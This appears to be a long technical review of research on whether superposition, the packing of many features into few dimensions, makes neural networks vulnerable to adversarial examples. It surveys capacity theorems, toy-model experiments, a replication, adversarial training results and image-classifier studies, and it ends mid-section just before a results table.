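With a grid step of 0.1 and 784 dimensions, the bound is on the order of 10^130 parameters. Robustness on the training set takes far fewer. Li and colleagues prove that Nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to classify N well-separated training points robustly. For a data set of MNIST's size, Nd is about 47 million. They suggest that this gap explains why adversarially trained networks can classify their training images almost perfectly under attack but do much worse on new ones.

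The exponential bound holds for the worst labelling, and nothing suggests that the labels of photographs resemble it. If the data lie on a k-dimensional curved surface inside the d-dimensional space, the required size is exponential in k rather than d. Li and colleagues cite work estimating that k is near 10 for handwritten digits. With k = 10, d = 784 and the same spacing of 0.1, the growth term in their lower bound is about 2, so the theorem gives no useful minimum size for a digit classifier.

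None of these examples involves superposition. In Nakkiran's first example, the classifier uses one direction in a space where every input has its own perpendicular axis. In his second example and in the grid example, it uses a single coordinate. The fragile clue is a non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, and a network of any width could benefit from using it. Robustness requires extra capacity for computation, such as rounding or recalling a label from a grid position. A small network can therefore be vulnerable and a larger one robust even when neither has overlapping features.

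### Scaling experiments since 2024

The most detailed measurements come from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They adversarially trained image classifiers with 6 million to 316 million parameters on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, with a budget of 8/255 per pixel. They then fitted the test loss to a formula used for language models. For synthetic images of perfect quality it reads

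loss = A/P^α + B/D^β + E

where P is the number of parameters, D the number of training images and E the loss that remains when both are unlimited. Larger networks and more data both helped, and when the synthetic images were good, the best use of extra computing power was to increase the two at about the same rate.

Network size alone did not predict robustness well. With training compute held fixed, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The previous record holder scored about one percentage point lower with 267 million parameters, though it had trained on fewer images. The group's best network, trained on 500 million images, reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. The formula predicts a ceiling near 90% for accuracy under attack.

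The attacks themselves account for part of that ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their own team the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had defeated the best network. Using these answers and those of GPT-4, they judged 727 of the images invalid, because the perturbation had hidden the object or made it look like another class. Assuming people would classify all the other test images correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Three raters from the research team are too few to establish a reliable human benchmark. Still, an image that people no longer recognise is not an adversarial example under the usual definition, so a network can misclassify it without superposition or any other defect.

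These results fit the general idea that robustness needs capacity, but they don't test the universal law directly. The law is about memorising noisy labels, and the networks used to fit the scaling formula had little opportunity to do that because they saw nearly every synthetic image only once. The networks also differed in both depth and width, but the fit uses only the total parameter count.

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) is more relevant to Nakkiran's hypothesis because its experiments vary how strongly a classifier favours simple functions. More complex classifiers tended to be more robust to PGD, FGSM and two related gradient attacks, but simpler classifiers were sometimes more robust to Pixle, an attack that uses only the model's output scores.

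For language models the pattern is less clear. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) describes the most capable models of its time as still not robust to adversarial attack. Two other works measure milder changes, not optimised to cause errors. In *FLUKE* (2025), spelling changes to mathematics problems affected 10% of results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 2% for versions with 70 billion and 405 billion. Negation affected 22%, 17% and 18% of results, respectively. *MGSM-Pro* (2026), which changes the names and numbers in such problems, found no consistent relation between size and robustness across model families. A model can handle rewording well and still fail against an attacker, so these results are weak evidence about adversarial examples.

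### From parameters to features per dimension

A theorem that robust networks need more parameters implies that they have fewer features per dimension only if the extra parameters widen the layer that represents the features, instead of adding depth, and the number of features grows more slowly than the width. Training must also use the extra width to move feature directions apart.

That last condition can fail even in the toy model. If we duplicate each hidden dimension of the pentagon, which has five features in two dimensions, and divide all the weights by √2, the overlaps in WᵀW do not change. The network therefore computes the same function, and the same attacks work. But it now has four hidden dimensions, so its features per dimension have fallen from 2.5 to 1.25. Shmalo avoids the equivalent problem by proving a version of his theorem that counts the distinct creases in the function,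 so redundant neurons do not change the count.

In one case, the link between capacity and overlap is almost exact. Bubeck and colleagues describe a network that assigns one neuron to each group of N/m training points with the same label, where N is the total number of training points. The neuron must give the same reading at N/m nearly perpendicular points, so its weight vector has a length of order √(N/m), and an attacker who moves the input along that vector changes the reading by that length times the distance moved. If we treat each training point as a feature, all the features in a group share one hidden direction, each row of WᵀW contains N/m ones, and the toy model's formula for the largest change in a reading also gives √(N/m).

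In this network, sharing neurons makes each reading sensitive. But the "features" are individual memorised examples with random labels, unlike the curves and floppy ears that researchers hope to find in image classifiers. The universal law also covers every other model that meets its conditions, however its features are arranged, so the example does not show that overlap is the general reason for the law.

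Theorems about computation in superposition relate the number of features a network computes to its size. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) shows that computing with features takes far more neurons than representing them. For a broad class of tasks that includes logical operations on pairs, a network needs at least on the order of √(F log F) neurons and F log F parameters to compute F features. Equivalently, a network with m neurons can compute at most on the order of m²/log m features.

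This upper limit on crowding loosens as networks grow. Ignoring constants and using logarithms to base 2, it allows about 100 features per neuron in a network of 1,000 neurons and about 750 in a network of 10,000. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) show that high densities are achievable in principle by constructing deep networks of width m that emulate Boolean circuits of width about m^1.5, up to logarithmic factors. A network 100 times wider could therefore hold about ten times as many features per neuron. Both results allow larger networks to be more crowded than small ones, but they don't predict what training will do.

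Adler and Shavit's bound could also support the opposite reading of the capacity theorems. If a robust classifier has to compute many intermediate features in place of one brittle clue, as in Nakkiran's second example, it needs more parameters because it has more features. Whether adversarial training adds or removes features therefore has to be measured.

Widening a network both adds capacity and reduces overlap, and the two effects can be the same size. In a network with one hidden layer, the number of parameters is roughly proportional to the width m, so doubling m lowers the universal law's bound by a factor of 1.41. In the toy model, doubling m with the number of features fixed lowers the attacker's largest gain by the same factor, if the features spread out evenly. The two explanations differ at fixed width, where the law's bound rises with the number of noisy examples the network has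 to fit, while interference rises with the number of features it stores.

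## Toy models in which features are packed more or less tightly

If superposition causes vulnerability, packing features more tightly should make a toy network easier to attack. Researchers have tested this by making the data sparser, which leads a network of fixed size to store more features, and by changing the number of classes relative to the layer's width.

### Making the data sparser

Elhage and colleagues trained ReLU toy models on increasingly sparse data and attacked each one with an L2 budget of a tenth of the average input length. They calculated the best perturbation for each feature from WᵀW and kept the one that most damaged the network's output. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose to more than three times the level of a network without it, closely following the number of features per dimension.

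Part of this agreement is arithmetic, because the attack and the measure are both computed from the same weight matrix. The experiment does show that the relation still holds in a trained model with a ReLU and a bias, but it leaves open whether an attacker who ignores the overlaps would find the same weakness.

Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 equally important features, 20 hidden dimensions and 30 levels of sparsity, ranging from every feature being present in every input to each being present 10% of the time. With the original attack, vulnerability correlated with features per dimension at about 0.99. Superposition began when each feature was present about 59% of the time, and arrangements more crowded than antipodal pairs appeared below about 25%.

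Gorton and Lewis's printed formula for features per dimension divides the sum of squared weights by n, the number of features, but it should divide by m, the number of dimensions. As printed, the formula gives the fraction of features that a network stores. For directions of unit length this fraction cannot exceed 1, so no network could meet their criterion for superposition, a value above 1. Dividing by m gives values of up to 5. The choice of divisor does not affect the correlation, because neither n nor m varies across the 30 networks.

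In their main experiments, Gorton and Lewis added a little noise to the input, to get around outputs where the ReLU blocks the gradient, and then took one step along the gradient of the total reconstruction error. They argue that the original attack, which starts from the overlaps, is ideal for changing a single output but may be far from ideal for raising the total error. With the gradient attack, vulnerability again rose with sparsity and with features per dimension. They also found that in an ordinary network, clean inputs activated a few features that barely overlapped, while attacked inputs activated many overlapping ones.

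Making the data sparser changes the test inputs as well as the packing, so the inputs could explain the trend. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should instead make a network harder to attack, because they leave more ReLUs at zero. Their attack budget should have the same effect, because it is a fixed fraction of the average input length and so shrinks as the data gets sparser. If feature values are uniform between 0 and 1, as in the original toy model, the budget falls from about 0.58 on the densest data to 0.18 on the sparsest. They also report the same trend in adversarially trained networks, which pack features differently from ordinary networks trained at the same sparsity.

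These experiments keep the width at 20 dimensions, so extra capacity cannot explain why the networks without superposition are robust. But those networks have room for only about 20 of the 100 features and ignore the rest.

### The dip at antipodal pairs

The gradient attack also produced a result that the simple account does not predict. Vulnerability dropped sharply when the networks arranged their features in antipodal pairs, then rose again as the packing became tighter. During the drop, a network with slightly less superposition was easier to attack than one with more.

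The formula for a single reading does not explain the dip, because it predicts that antipodal pairs are easier to attack than the less crowded triangle. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some patterns of overlap are easier to exploit than others, and list the dip among the findings that still need an explanation.

The ReLU may partly explain why vulnerability rises again when features are packed more tightly than in antipodal pairs. The two readings in a pair always have opposite signs, so at most one output can be above zero, and an attacker cannot inflate both at once. In a pentagon, neighbouring features overlap positively, so one perturbation can raise several outputs together. This effect would not explain why pairs are less vulnerable than triangles, where all the overlaps are also negative.

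The dip may also depend on the attack used. A correlation of 0.99 makes a large dip unlikely under the original attack, and a single gradient step is a weak attack by current standards. PGD with many restarts would show whether antipodal pairs are more robust or just harder to exploit with one gradient step.

### A classification task with a known answer

Because reconstructing a list of numbers differs from classifying an image, Stevinson and colleagues built their experiments around picking the class with the most evidence, which they call the argmax task. Each of the k classes has p numbers as evidence, most of them zero and the rest between 0 and 1. A linear encoder compresses all kp numbers into m dimensions, and a linear decoder scores the classes. The trained networks classified more than 95% of inputs correctly.

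The group attacked them with PGD, using 50 steps and five restarts, and measured the cosine similarity between each successful perturbation and the one that Proposition 1 predicts from the weights. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It averaged 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random directions scored about 0. Adding a ReLU and biases to the decoder left the two larger results unchanged.

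In the summer of 2026, an independent team retrained these networks and found a similarity of 1.00 in all three cases. The team thinks its figures are higher because its attacks ran to the last step, while the original attacks stopped as soon as the prediction changed. It also ran two checks that affect how far the result can be relied on.

First, the replicators compared PGD with random perturbations that succeeded. Any successful attack must move the input towards the boundary between two classes, so a similarity of zero is too weak a baseline. Successful random perturbations had a similarity of 0.64 to the predicted direction with 6 classes, 0.43 with 30 and 0.21 with 90. PGD perturbations were still much closer to the predicted direction, especially in the larger networks.

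Second, they attacked networks that had as many dimensions as classes. The perturbations matched the formula there too but did not produce adversarial examples. A close match alone is therefore not evidence of superposition.

Attacks that do not use the network's gradients matched the formula less well. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions and a smaller budget, Stevinson and colleagues found a similarity of 0.97 for PGD and 0.79 for SPSA, which estimates the gradient by trying small changes to the input. Square Attack, a random search that uses only the class scores, reached 0.55. They describe these results as preliminary evidence that the mechanism is not specific to gradient attacks.

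In a more informative experiment, the group removed the overlaps of one class by forcing its direction to stay perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then left that class's inputs alone but still changed the inputs of other uninvolved classes. Within a single network, the overlaps determined which irrelevant inputs the attacker changed.

### Removing the overlap

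When m equals k, every class can have a direction perpendicular to all the others, and the networks learned such directions. Stevinson and colleagues attacked these networks 1,000 times, and no attack succeeded at any budget they tried. The attempts were independent, so the true success rate is unlikely to exceed about 0.3%.

They also measured robust accuracy with a budget of 0.2 while varying the ratio of classes to dimensions, k/m. The table compares their results with those of the replication.

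| k/m | Classes, m = 2 | Original | Replication | Classes, m = 5 | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 98.7% | 100% | 5 | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 4 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 10 | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 6 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 15 | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 8 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 20 | 33.5% | 30.1% |

In the first row, where m equals k, robust accuracy was 98.7% with two dimensions and 92.0% with five, even though all 1,000 attacks failed. The two measures can differ because an attack counts as successful only if it changes the prediction and leaves the correct class unchanged. Robust accuracy also counts inputs that the network got wrong before the attack. It can fall further if a perturbation gives another class the most evidence and the experimenter still scores the prediction against the old label. The published figures do not separate these cases, so the count of successful attacks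 is better evidence that adversarial examples disappeared.

Both teams found a large fall down each column, but its size differed. The replicators believe their two-dimensional networks were more robust because they trained for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000. They attribute their lower figures in five dimensions to a stronger attack. The original paper describes an attack with random starting points and five restarts, but the released code lacked both. When the replicators ran that code unchanged, robust accuracy at m = 5 rose from 95.0% to 97.0% as k/m went from 1 to 2, so the steady decline depends on using an adequate attack.

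### Packing, width and the number of classes

Making m equal to k removes the overlap, but it also adds capacity, which could be why the attacks fail. To separate the two effects, Stevinson and colleagues compare results within the table's columns, where the width is fixed, and within its rows, where k/m is fixed and the width varies. Robust accuracy falls within a column, which cannot be due to a narrower layer. They conclude that packing drives the vulnerability and that extra width gives some additional protection.

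The first half of that conclusion, which rests on the fixed-width comparison, has better support than the second, which rests on the matched-ratio comparison. In the original figures, the wider network does better at ratios of 2, 3 and 4 but worse at a ratio of 1. In the replication, the narrower network does better at ratios of 1 and 2, the two are level at 3, and the wider one does better only at 4. So the benefit of width at a fixed ratio is uncertain.

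The fixed-width comparison has its own problem, because each step down a column adds classes, which makes the task harder and gives the attacker more wrong answers to aim for. Across columns, robust accuracy in the original experiment was 11.1% with 8 classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with 10 classes in five dimensions. The replication found 18.7% and 70.5%. The number of classes alone can't explain the fall in robust accuracy down a column, since the network with more classes was far more robust here. But these networks also differ in width, which the fixed-width comparison avoids.

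No choice of networks can avoid this, because any two of k, m and k/m determine the third. Shi and colleagues make a related objection to the experiment with m equal to k. They think it tests the proposed mechanism but does not show what would happen if a network of fixed width, with more features than dimensions, stored them all at right angles. No experiment could show that, because such an arrangement is impossible. The objection still limits the experiment's relevance to defences, because a designer who cannot widen the layer or drop features cannot reproduce the condition in which the attacks failed.

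Even with k and m fixed, an experimenter can vary how the overlap is distributed. The replicators attacked every ordered pair of classes and found that attacks succeeded more often between classes with stronger interference in the decoder. All the pairs in a network share the same width, number of classes and training data, so none of these can explain the difference. In the basic task, the evidence for each class occurs independently, so chance in training largely decides which classes overlap. The result is therefore the best available answer to the objection about width, but it concerns the distribution of overlap and does not show that a network could reduce its total overlap without losing anything.

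Together, these experiments are strong evidence that overlap is enough to make small, nearly linear networks vulnerable. They are weaker evidence that reducing superposition at fixed capacity makes a network robust, because the most robust networks had either more dimensions or fewer features to store.

### Correlated inputs and attack transfer

Proposition 2 implies that an attack should transfer between two networks if their feature directions have the same arrangement. To test this, Stevinson and colleagues needed a way to make independently trained networks agree on an arrangement, and they used correlations in the data. In one condition, the inputs for different classes were active independently. In another, each class had a partner, and the inputs of the two were active together. The third placed the classes in a circle and made neighbours likely to be active at the same time:

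probability that an input for class c is active = p₀ + A cos(φ + 2πc/k)

Here p₀ is a base rate, A sets the strength of the correlation, and the angle φ is drawn at random for each example.

For each condition, the group trained 10 networks from different random starting points and compared all 45 pairs. It measured how similar two networks were by correlating their tables of cosine similarities between classes. It then made attacks on one network in each pair and tried them on the other.

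| Correlation between inputs | Similarity of arrangement (6 classes, 2 dimensions) | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Partners | 0.47 | 33% |
| Circle | 0.92 | 98% |

Independent inputs don favor placing any one class next to another, so the order differs between training runs and attacks seldom transfer. Correlations around a circle fix the order, and little else varies between runs. The similarity was almost as high in larger networks, at 0.80 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Partners had less influence in the larger networks, where the similarity they produced fell to 0.25, not far above the 0.17 for independent inputs.

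The replicators found the same ordering of the three conditions, though the sizes differed because they had to choose some of the settings themselves. The experiment has a confound, because the correlations change the inputs as well as the arrangement. When neighbouring classes are often active together, the correct class may lead by a smaller margin, which makes any perturbation in roughly the right direction more likely to work. Comparing similar and dissimilar pairs of networks within one condition would test the effect of the arrangement alone.

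### When features that occur together merge

Stevinson and colleagues attribute the effect of correlations to what they call interference avoidance. Features that are often active together do the most damage if they overlap, so training should place them at right angles. The replicators found that this holds only when the layer is wide enough. They varied the probability that a class's partner was active when the class was, at several layer widths. Partners stayed close to perpendicular or moved further apart in wider layers, but in narrow ones they turned towards each other as the probability rose, until every pair had merged and about three directions remained.

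Elhage and colleagues had already seen this in their reconstruction models. If two features a and b always occur together and the network has capacity for only one, it stores their combination, (a + b)/√2, and discards the difference between them. They trained networks with two dimensions on three such pairs. When features were present between 25% and 50% of the time, all three pairs merged. Below about 5%, none did, and the six features formed a hexagon with the two features of each pair next to each other.

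Merging complicates the link between packing and vulnerability. A network that gives two classes the same direction cannot tell them apart on either ordinary or attacked inputs. It also uses fewer distinct directions than there are classes, so k/m overstates how many features it keeps separate. Correlations still make networks more alike, which attack transfer requires, but not always by keeping related features apart.

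### Unusual combinations of features

All of these attacks make small changes to many inputs at once. *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, a study by Wilkinson and Anley at the security company NCC Group, exploited interference without relying on small perturbations. They reasoned that training prepares a network for combinations of features that occur in the data, but does little to prevent interference between features that never appear together. Someone who knows the feature directions could therefore choose an unusual combination that adds up to a feature the input does not contain.

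Wilkinson and Anley built a classifier for MNIST digits with two branches that share a layer of 128 features, trained with a penalty on activity to encourage sparsity. The direct branch sends these features straight to the output layer. The compressed branch reduces them to two dimensions, reconstructs them as in the original toy model, and then uses the same output layer. On test digits, the direct branch was 95.81% accurate and the compressed branch 94.34%. Nearly 40 features shared the two dimensions, far more than the five that share them when features are independent. Wilkinson and Anley attribute this difference to correlations in real images.

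In the two-dimensional space, the directions for the digit 5 lay between those for 3 and those for 0. The two researchers added together the images that most activate one feature of a 3 and one feature of a 0. The squeezed branch confidently classified the result as a 5, while the direct branch gave no class a strong score and scored 3 highest. They then drew a combination of a 3 and a 0 by hand, using only black and white pixels. Only features of 3s and 0s were active before the squeeze, but the features of 5s were also active after it, and the squeezed branch again classified the image as a 5.

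This experiment is better controlled than most toy experiments. The two branches receive the same image and features and share an output layer, so the false 5 must come from the compression. The result shows that interference can create a feature that was absent from the input, without a gradient attack or precisely chosen pixel values.

However, these images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because they are not small changes to a digit, and a 3 drawn over a 0 has no correct label to preserve. Wilkinson and Anley say they do not claim to explain ordinary perturbation attacks. They demonstrate the method on two images and give no success rate. Their text is unfinished, with placeholders for some graphs and labels.

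They also asked whether features in larger networks would overlap enough for such attacks. In toy models with independent features, they measured each feature's largest overlap with any other and averaged the results. They express overlap as an angle, with 0 degrees for perpendicular features. The average fell as the layer widened and levelled off near 8 degrees, a cosine similarity of about 0.14. It then rose to about 12 degrees, or 0.21, between 256 and 512 dimensions. They have no compelling explanation for this rise. The number of stored features grew in proportion to the width over the whole range, so wider layers were no less crowded.

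Wilkinson and Anley also studied a real language model, using Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. In one autoencoder with about 65,000 features, the average feature had a cosine similarity of 0.49 to its closest neighbour and 0.25 to its 27th closest. Four of those 27 neighbours, if fully active, could therefore add up to a normal reading of an absent feature. But close neighbours in a language model often have related meanings, and the researchers could not say how much of the overlap comes from packing unrelated features together. An attacker would also need to activate all four neighbours at the same position in the text, which the researchers expect to be difficult because the model's attention mechanism controls what information is brought together there.

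## What adversarial training does to feature packing in toy models

Another way to test the link between superposition and vulnerability is to train a network to resist attacks, then measure how tightly it packs its features. Elhage and colleagues, Gorton and Lewis, and Elimadi did this with ReLU toy models, and all found less superposition after adversarial training. This supports Claim 4, at least for toy models. It is less clear why superposition falls, and none of these studies reports how much accuracy the robust networks lost on clean inputs.

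### The trial of 2022

Elhage and colleagues tried to remove superposition with adversarial training because superposition makes networks hard to interpret. To limit computation, they chose a feature at random and perturbed the input along that feature's row of WᵀW, the direction that most changes the model's output for that feature. Superposition fell, but it disappeared only when the perturbation was 80% as long as the input, compared with 10% in their measurements of vulnerability. If an input contains a single feature, an 80% perturbation can remove most of it, so the network was no longer learning to resist small changes. They found this unsatisfying and suggested that stronger attacks might work better, but went no further because adversarial training is complex and computationally demanding.

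An easier method was to add to the loss an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of the hidden activations. This removes superposition from the toy models but worsens reconstruction. Elhage and colleagues interpret the penalty as eliminating features below a certain importance.

They also argue that a small reduction in superposition should barely raise the loss, because ordinary training settles at a point where slight changes in the amount of superposition have almost no effect on it. Larger reductions would raise the loss more.

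### Fewer features per dimension

Gorton and Lewis trained new networks on their 30 levels of sparsity, again with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions. The loss gave equal weight to clean and attacked inputs:

loss = ½ L(x) + ½ L(x_adv)

They made each attacked input x_adv with their one-step gradient attack, using a perturbation budget of 10% of the input's length. They trained for 150,000 steps, as long runs are common in adversarial training.

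At each level of sparsity, the adversarially trained network had fewer features per dimension than the ordinary one and was less vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis examined one pair of networks more closely and found that the mean interference between different features was about twice as high in the ordinary network. In the adversarially trained one, attacked inputs activated only a few features, much as clean inputs did.

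These results show that adversarial training changes the packing, but they do not explain how training determines what the network gives up. Elimadi tried to explain this in August 2026.

### The feature-dropping account

Elimadi argues that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network drop its non-robust features. The experiments compare separately trained networks rather than following one network as it loses features. A feature counts as dropped if its column in W has a length below 0.01.

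The first experiment repeated Gorton and Lewis's set-up with 100 identically distributed features. Adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary networks did at sparsities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90. Elimadi chose these four levels because the effect consistently appears in that range, so the consistency across them is not independent evidence. At a sparsity of 0.7 or less, both kinds of network dropped most features. At 0.98 or more, both kept all of them, so the account does not apply to very sparse data.

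The count also depends on the threshold. A column of length 0.01 returns only a ten-thousandth of its feature's strength to the output, so the count includes some features that the network barely stores. It also doesn't reflect any reduction in features per dimension that comes from shortening columns that stay above the threshold.

In a second experiment, Elimadi decided in advance which features would be fragile by multiplying a random 30 of the 100 features by 6.0 and the other 70 by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity. The ordinary network dropped none at sparsities of 0.88 and 0.90.

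The match is perfect, but the data make it hard to avoid. Elimadi's code sets a value to zero unless it exceeds the sparsity threshold, so at a sparsity of 0.88 every feature that is present starts between 0.88 and 1 before scaling. This gives the following figures:

| | Strong features | Weak features |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 30 | 70 |
| Value when present | 5.28 to 6 | 0.18 to 0.2 |
| Average number present in an input | 3.6 | 8.4 |
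| Share of the data's total variance | 99.74% | 0.26% |

The strong features account for almost all of an input's length, which averages a little over 10, so the attack budget is about 1.0, five times the largest value a weak feature can take. An attacker can erase all the weak features in a typical input with about half the budget, but can't erase even one strong feature with all of it. Across the four levels of sparsity, the budget is about five to seven times the largest weak value.

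A strong feature is 30 times larger than a weak one, so it matters 900 times as much under a squared-error loss. The weak features are therefore unimportant as well as fragile, and the experiment cannot show which property led the network to drop them. The loss in the original toy model includes a weight for each feature, so an experimenter could separate the two explanations by making errors on weak features count 900 times as much and checking whether adversarial training still removes them. Giving the features a wide range of sizes would also show whether the cut-off moves with the attack budget.

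Elimadi acknowledges that the weak features only approximate non-robust features in the original sense. A weak feature here predicts no label, only itself.

### Fragile features or a crowded layer

Elimadi gives two reasons why fragile features would hinder adversarial training. First, the target is always the clean input, so every feature an attacker changes adds to the error. Second, fragile features interfere badly with the others.

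The first reason doesn't account for the fixed limit on the perturbation's size. Suppose a network had 100 dimensions and stored every feature at unit length in its own perpendicular direction. Leaving aside the ReLU and the bias, a perturbation of length ε would add a squared error of ε², whether it moved one strong feature or 50 weak ones. Dropping the weak features would therefore worsen the reconstruction without making the attack less effective.

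The calculation changes when the layer has only 20 dimensions. If n unit vectors spread evenly over m dimensions, an attacker with budget ε can add a total squared error of up to (n/m)²ε² across the outputs. With a budget of 1.0, this is 25 if the network stores all 100 features and 2.25 if it stores only the 30 strong ones. Dropping the weak features adds an average squared error of 0.3. The ReLU would reduce the error the attacker can add, but the gap is large enough that dropping the weak features should still be worthwhile. By this reasoning, the network drops features because the layer is crowded, and it chooses the weak ones because losing them adds the least error.

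The experiment with identical features supports the same conclusion. At a sparsity of 0.88, the budget was about 0.32 and every feature present had a value of at least 0.88, so the attacker could not erase any feature. No feature was more fragile than another, yet adversarial training led the network to store fewer features. Elimadi attributes the effect to distinct classes of features, but these data contained only one class.

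As evidence for the second reason, Elimadi sums each feature's overlaps with all the others and finds higher totals for dropped features than for kept ones. The printed formula uses WWᵀ, which compares the 20 hidden dimensions with each other. Comparing the 100 features requires WᵀW, which the code presumably uses.

A bigger difficulty is that Elimadi normalises W before measuring the overlaps. If that means scaling every column to unit length, the direction of a dropped feature is a remnant that the network does not use. A kept feature in an antipodal pair has an overlap of −1 with its partner, and its overlaps with the two members of any other pair cancel. A dropped feature's overlaps with the members of each pair also cancel, so its total is near zero. The kept features would then have lower totals even if the network had dropped features at random. Measuring the overlaps early in training,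 before the features disappear, would be a better test.

A simple test of this account would be to adversarially train a network that is 100 dimensions wide. Training should remove the weak features there too if fragility alone explains their removal, but should leave them in place if crowding is the reason.

An earlier theory describes what adversarial training can do when there is enough room. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, studied inputs made from d perpendicular features, of which about k are present at a time, with a label that depends on a weighted sum of the features. They proved that ordinary gradient descent gives many neurons in a two-layer ReLU network weights of roughly this form:

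w ≈ (feature j) + (k/d) × (a weighted sum of all the other features)

They call the second part a dense mixture. It hardly affects the neuron's response to ordinary inputs, which contain few features, but an attacker can exploit it by changing all the features slightly. If 28 of 10,000 features are present, a perturbation along the mixture affects the neuron about 100 times as much as an ordinary input of the same length does, ignoring constants.

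In Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, adversarial training starts from the ordinary network and makes it robust by removing these mixtures, which changes only a small part of the weights. They conclude that adversarial training neither adds robust features nor removes non-robust ones, which is the opposite of Elimadi's account.

Both accounts could be right in their own settings. The dense mixture resembles interference because it makes a neuron that reads one feature respond to others. However, gradient descent builds it up because the weighted sum correlates with the label, not because the network lacks space. A network with d dimensions for d features can therefore remove the mixture and keep every feature, but one with 20 dimensions for 100 features cannot remove all of its overlap while keeping every feature. Bereska and colleagues report a related dependence on capacity in image networks,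 where adversarial training tended to increase the number of features they counted in wider networks.

### Fewer features or a better arrangement

Gorton and Lewis found that adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict. They conjecture that the features in these networks overlap in a pattern that is harder to exploit. If so, adversarial training improves how features are arranged as well as reducing their number.

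The halved interference does not establish this. The total squared overlap of n unit vectors in m dimensions is lowest when they are evenly spread, at n(n − m)/m. In 20 dimensions, that minimum is 120 for 60 features and about 60 for 46. A network could therefore halve its squared interference by storing about a quarter fewer features, without arranging them any better.

The extra robustness is better evidence, but the comparison favours the adversarially trained networks. They store fewer features at any given sparsity, so they match an ordinary network's features per dimension only on sparser data, where the attack budget is smaller. That measure also leaves out the biases, and a more negative bias protects absent features even if the overlaps between features stay the same.

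Gorton and Lewis used the same one-step gradient attack for training and for their main tests. A network trained this way may learn to make that one step misleading while remaining vulnerable to other attacks. Testing with PGD and many restarts could detect this.

When they drew the overlaps as graphs, ordinary and adversarially trained networks had very similar geometries at the same sparsity. The arrangement could still have improved without the graphs showing it, because each line represents a squared overlap. Features that point the same way therefore look identical to features that point in opposite directions. The sign can matter a great deal, as Stevinson and colleagues demonstrate with two three-class models, and adversarial training could have replaced positive overlaps with negative ones without changing the graphs much. Elimadi does find that the remaining features are close to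 antipodal, the arrangement at which vulnerability dipped in Gorton and Lewis's ordinary networks.

One experiment could separate the effect of storing fewer features from the effect of arranging them better. The experimenter would note which features an adversarially trained network kept, then train an ordinary network on the same data with a loss that ignores errors on all the others. The two networks would then store roughly the same features and face the same inputs and budget. If they were equally robust, the number of features would explain the improvement. Any remaining gap would have to come from the arrangement, the lengths of the columns or the biases. Until someone runs this experiment, there is strong evidence for fewer features but only suggestive evidence for a better arrangement.

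### What the network gives up

The published results don't report how much accuracy a network loses by dropping features, but this can be estimated from the data. When a network drops a feature, its best output is that feature's average value, and the resulting error equals the feature's variance. If 100 features are equally important, dropping one loses 1% of the total variance. In Elimadi's second experiment, dropping 70 of the 100 features loses only 0.26%, so the number of dropped features is a poor measure of the accuracy lost.

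These figures slightly overstate the net increase in error on clean inputs, because an ordinary network already reconstructs its features imperfectly, and the remaining features are subject to less interference once the others are gone. The error is still likely to rise overall, because ordinary training minimises it.

The network mainly loses features that are small, rare or unimportant to the training task. A low average error can hide this. Elhage and colleagues note that language models store information about people who probably appear less than once in a million tokens (word fragments). Dropping the feature for such a person would barely change the average error, but the network would fail on every text in which that person mattered.

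A network has less room to drop features when it classifies inputs than when it reconstructs them. In Stevinson and colleagues' task, the network picks the class with the most evidence. Every class is the right answer for some inputs, so a network that drops a class gets all of those inputs wrong. They list how adversarial training affects the arrangement of features as future work. Their task would be a stricter test of this than reconstruction, because a network that has to keep all its classes could become more robust only by arranging them better or by changing how it reads them.

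## Image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output

The class vectors w_c in the output layer of a network that classifies photographs act as features whose directions can be read from the weights, even though nobody can list all the network's features. Stevinson and colleagues controlled how much these directions overlap by inserting a linear layer of m dimensions just before the k class scores.

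Their main network was a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and combines information from them using attention. It had 12 layers of 384 dimensions. They trained it together with the narrow layer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), setting m between k/5 and k. STL-10 has ten classes but only 5,000 labelled training images, too few for a ViT this size, so they used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, for that dataset. They also repeated the CIFAR experiments with ResNet-50 and with MLP-Mixer, which uses neither attention nor convolution.

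### Two profiles of one attack

If an attack moves the activations from source class s towards target class t along w_t − w_s, the difference between the two classes' output weights, the score of any other class c changes in proportion to w_c · (w_t − w_s). The latent profile lists this number for every class. The input profile is computed at the pixels and lists how strongly the perturbation pushes along the gradient of each class's score. If the overlaps between the output weights shape the attack, the two profiles should be correlated.

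Stevinson and colleagues leave the source and target classes out of the correlation. A successful attack raises the target's score relative to the source's in any network, so including them would inflate the result. The correlation across the remaining classes tests whether the attack also changes the scores of unrelated classes by the amounts predicted from the overlaps.

The table gives the ViT results for a budget of 2/255 per pixel. Overlap is the average size of the interference between two class vectors.

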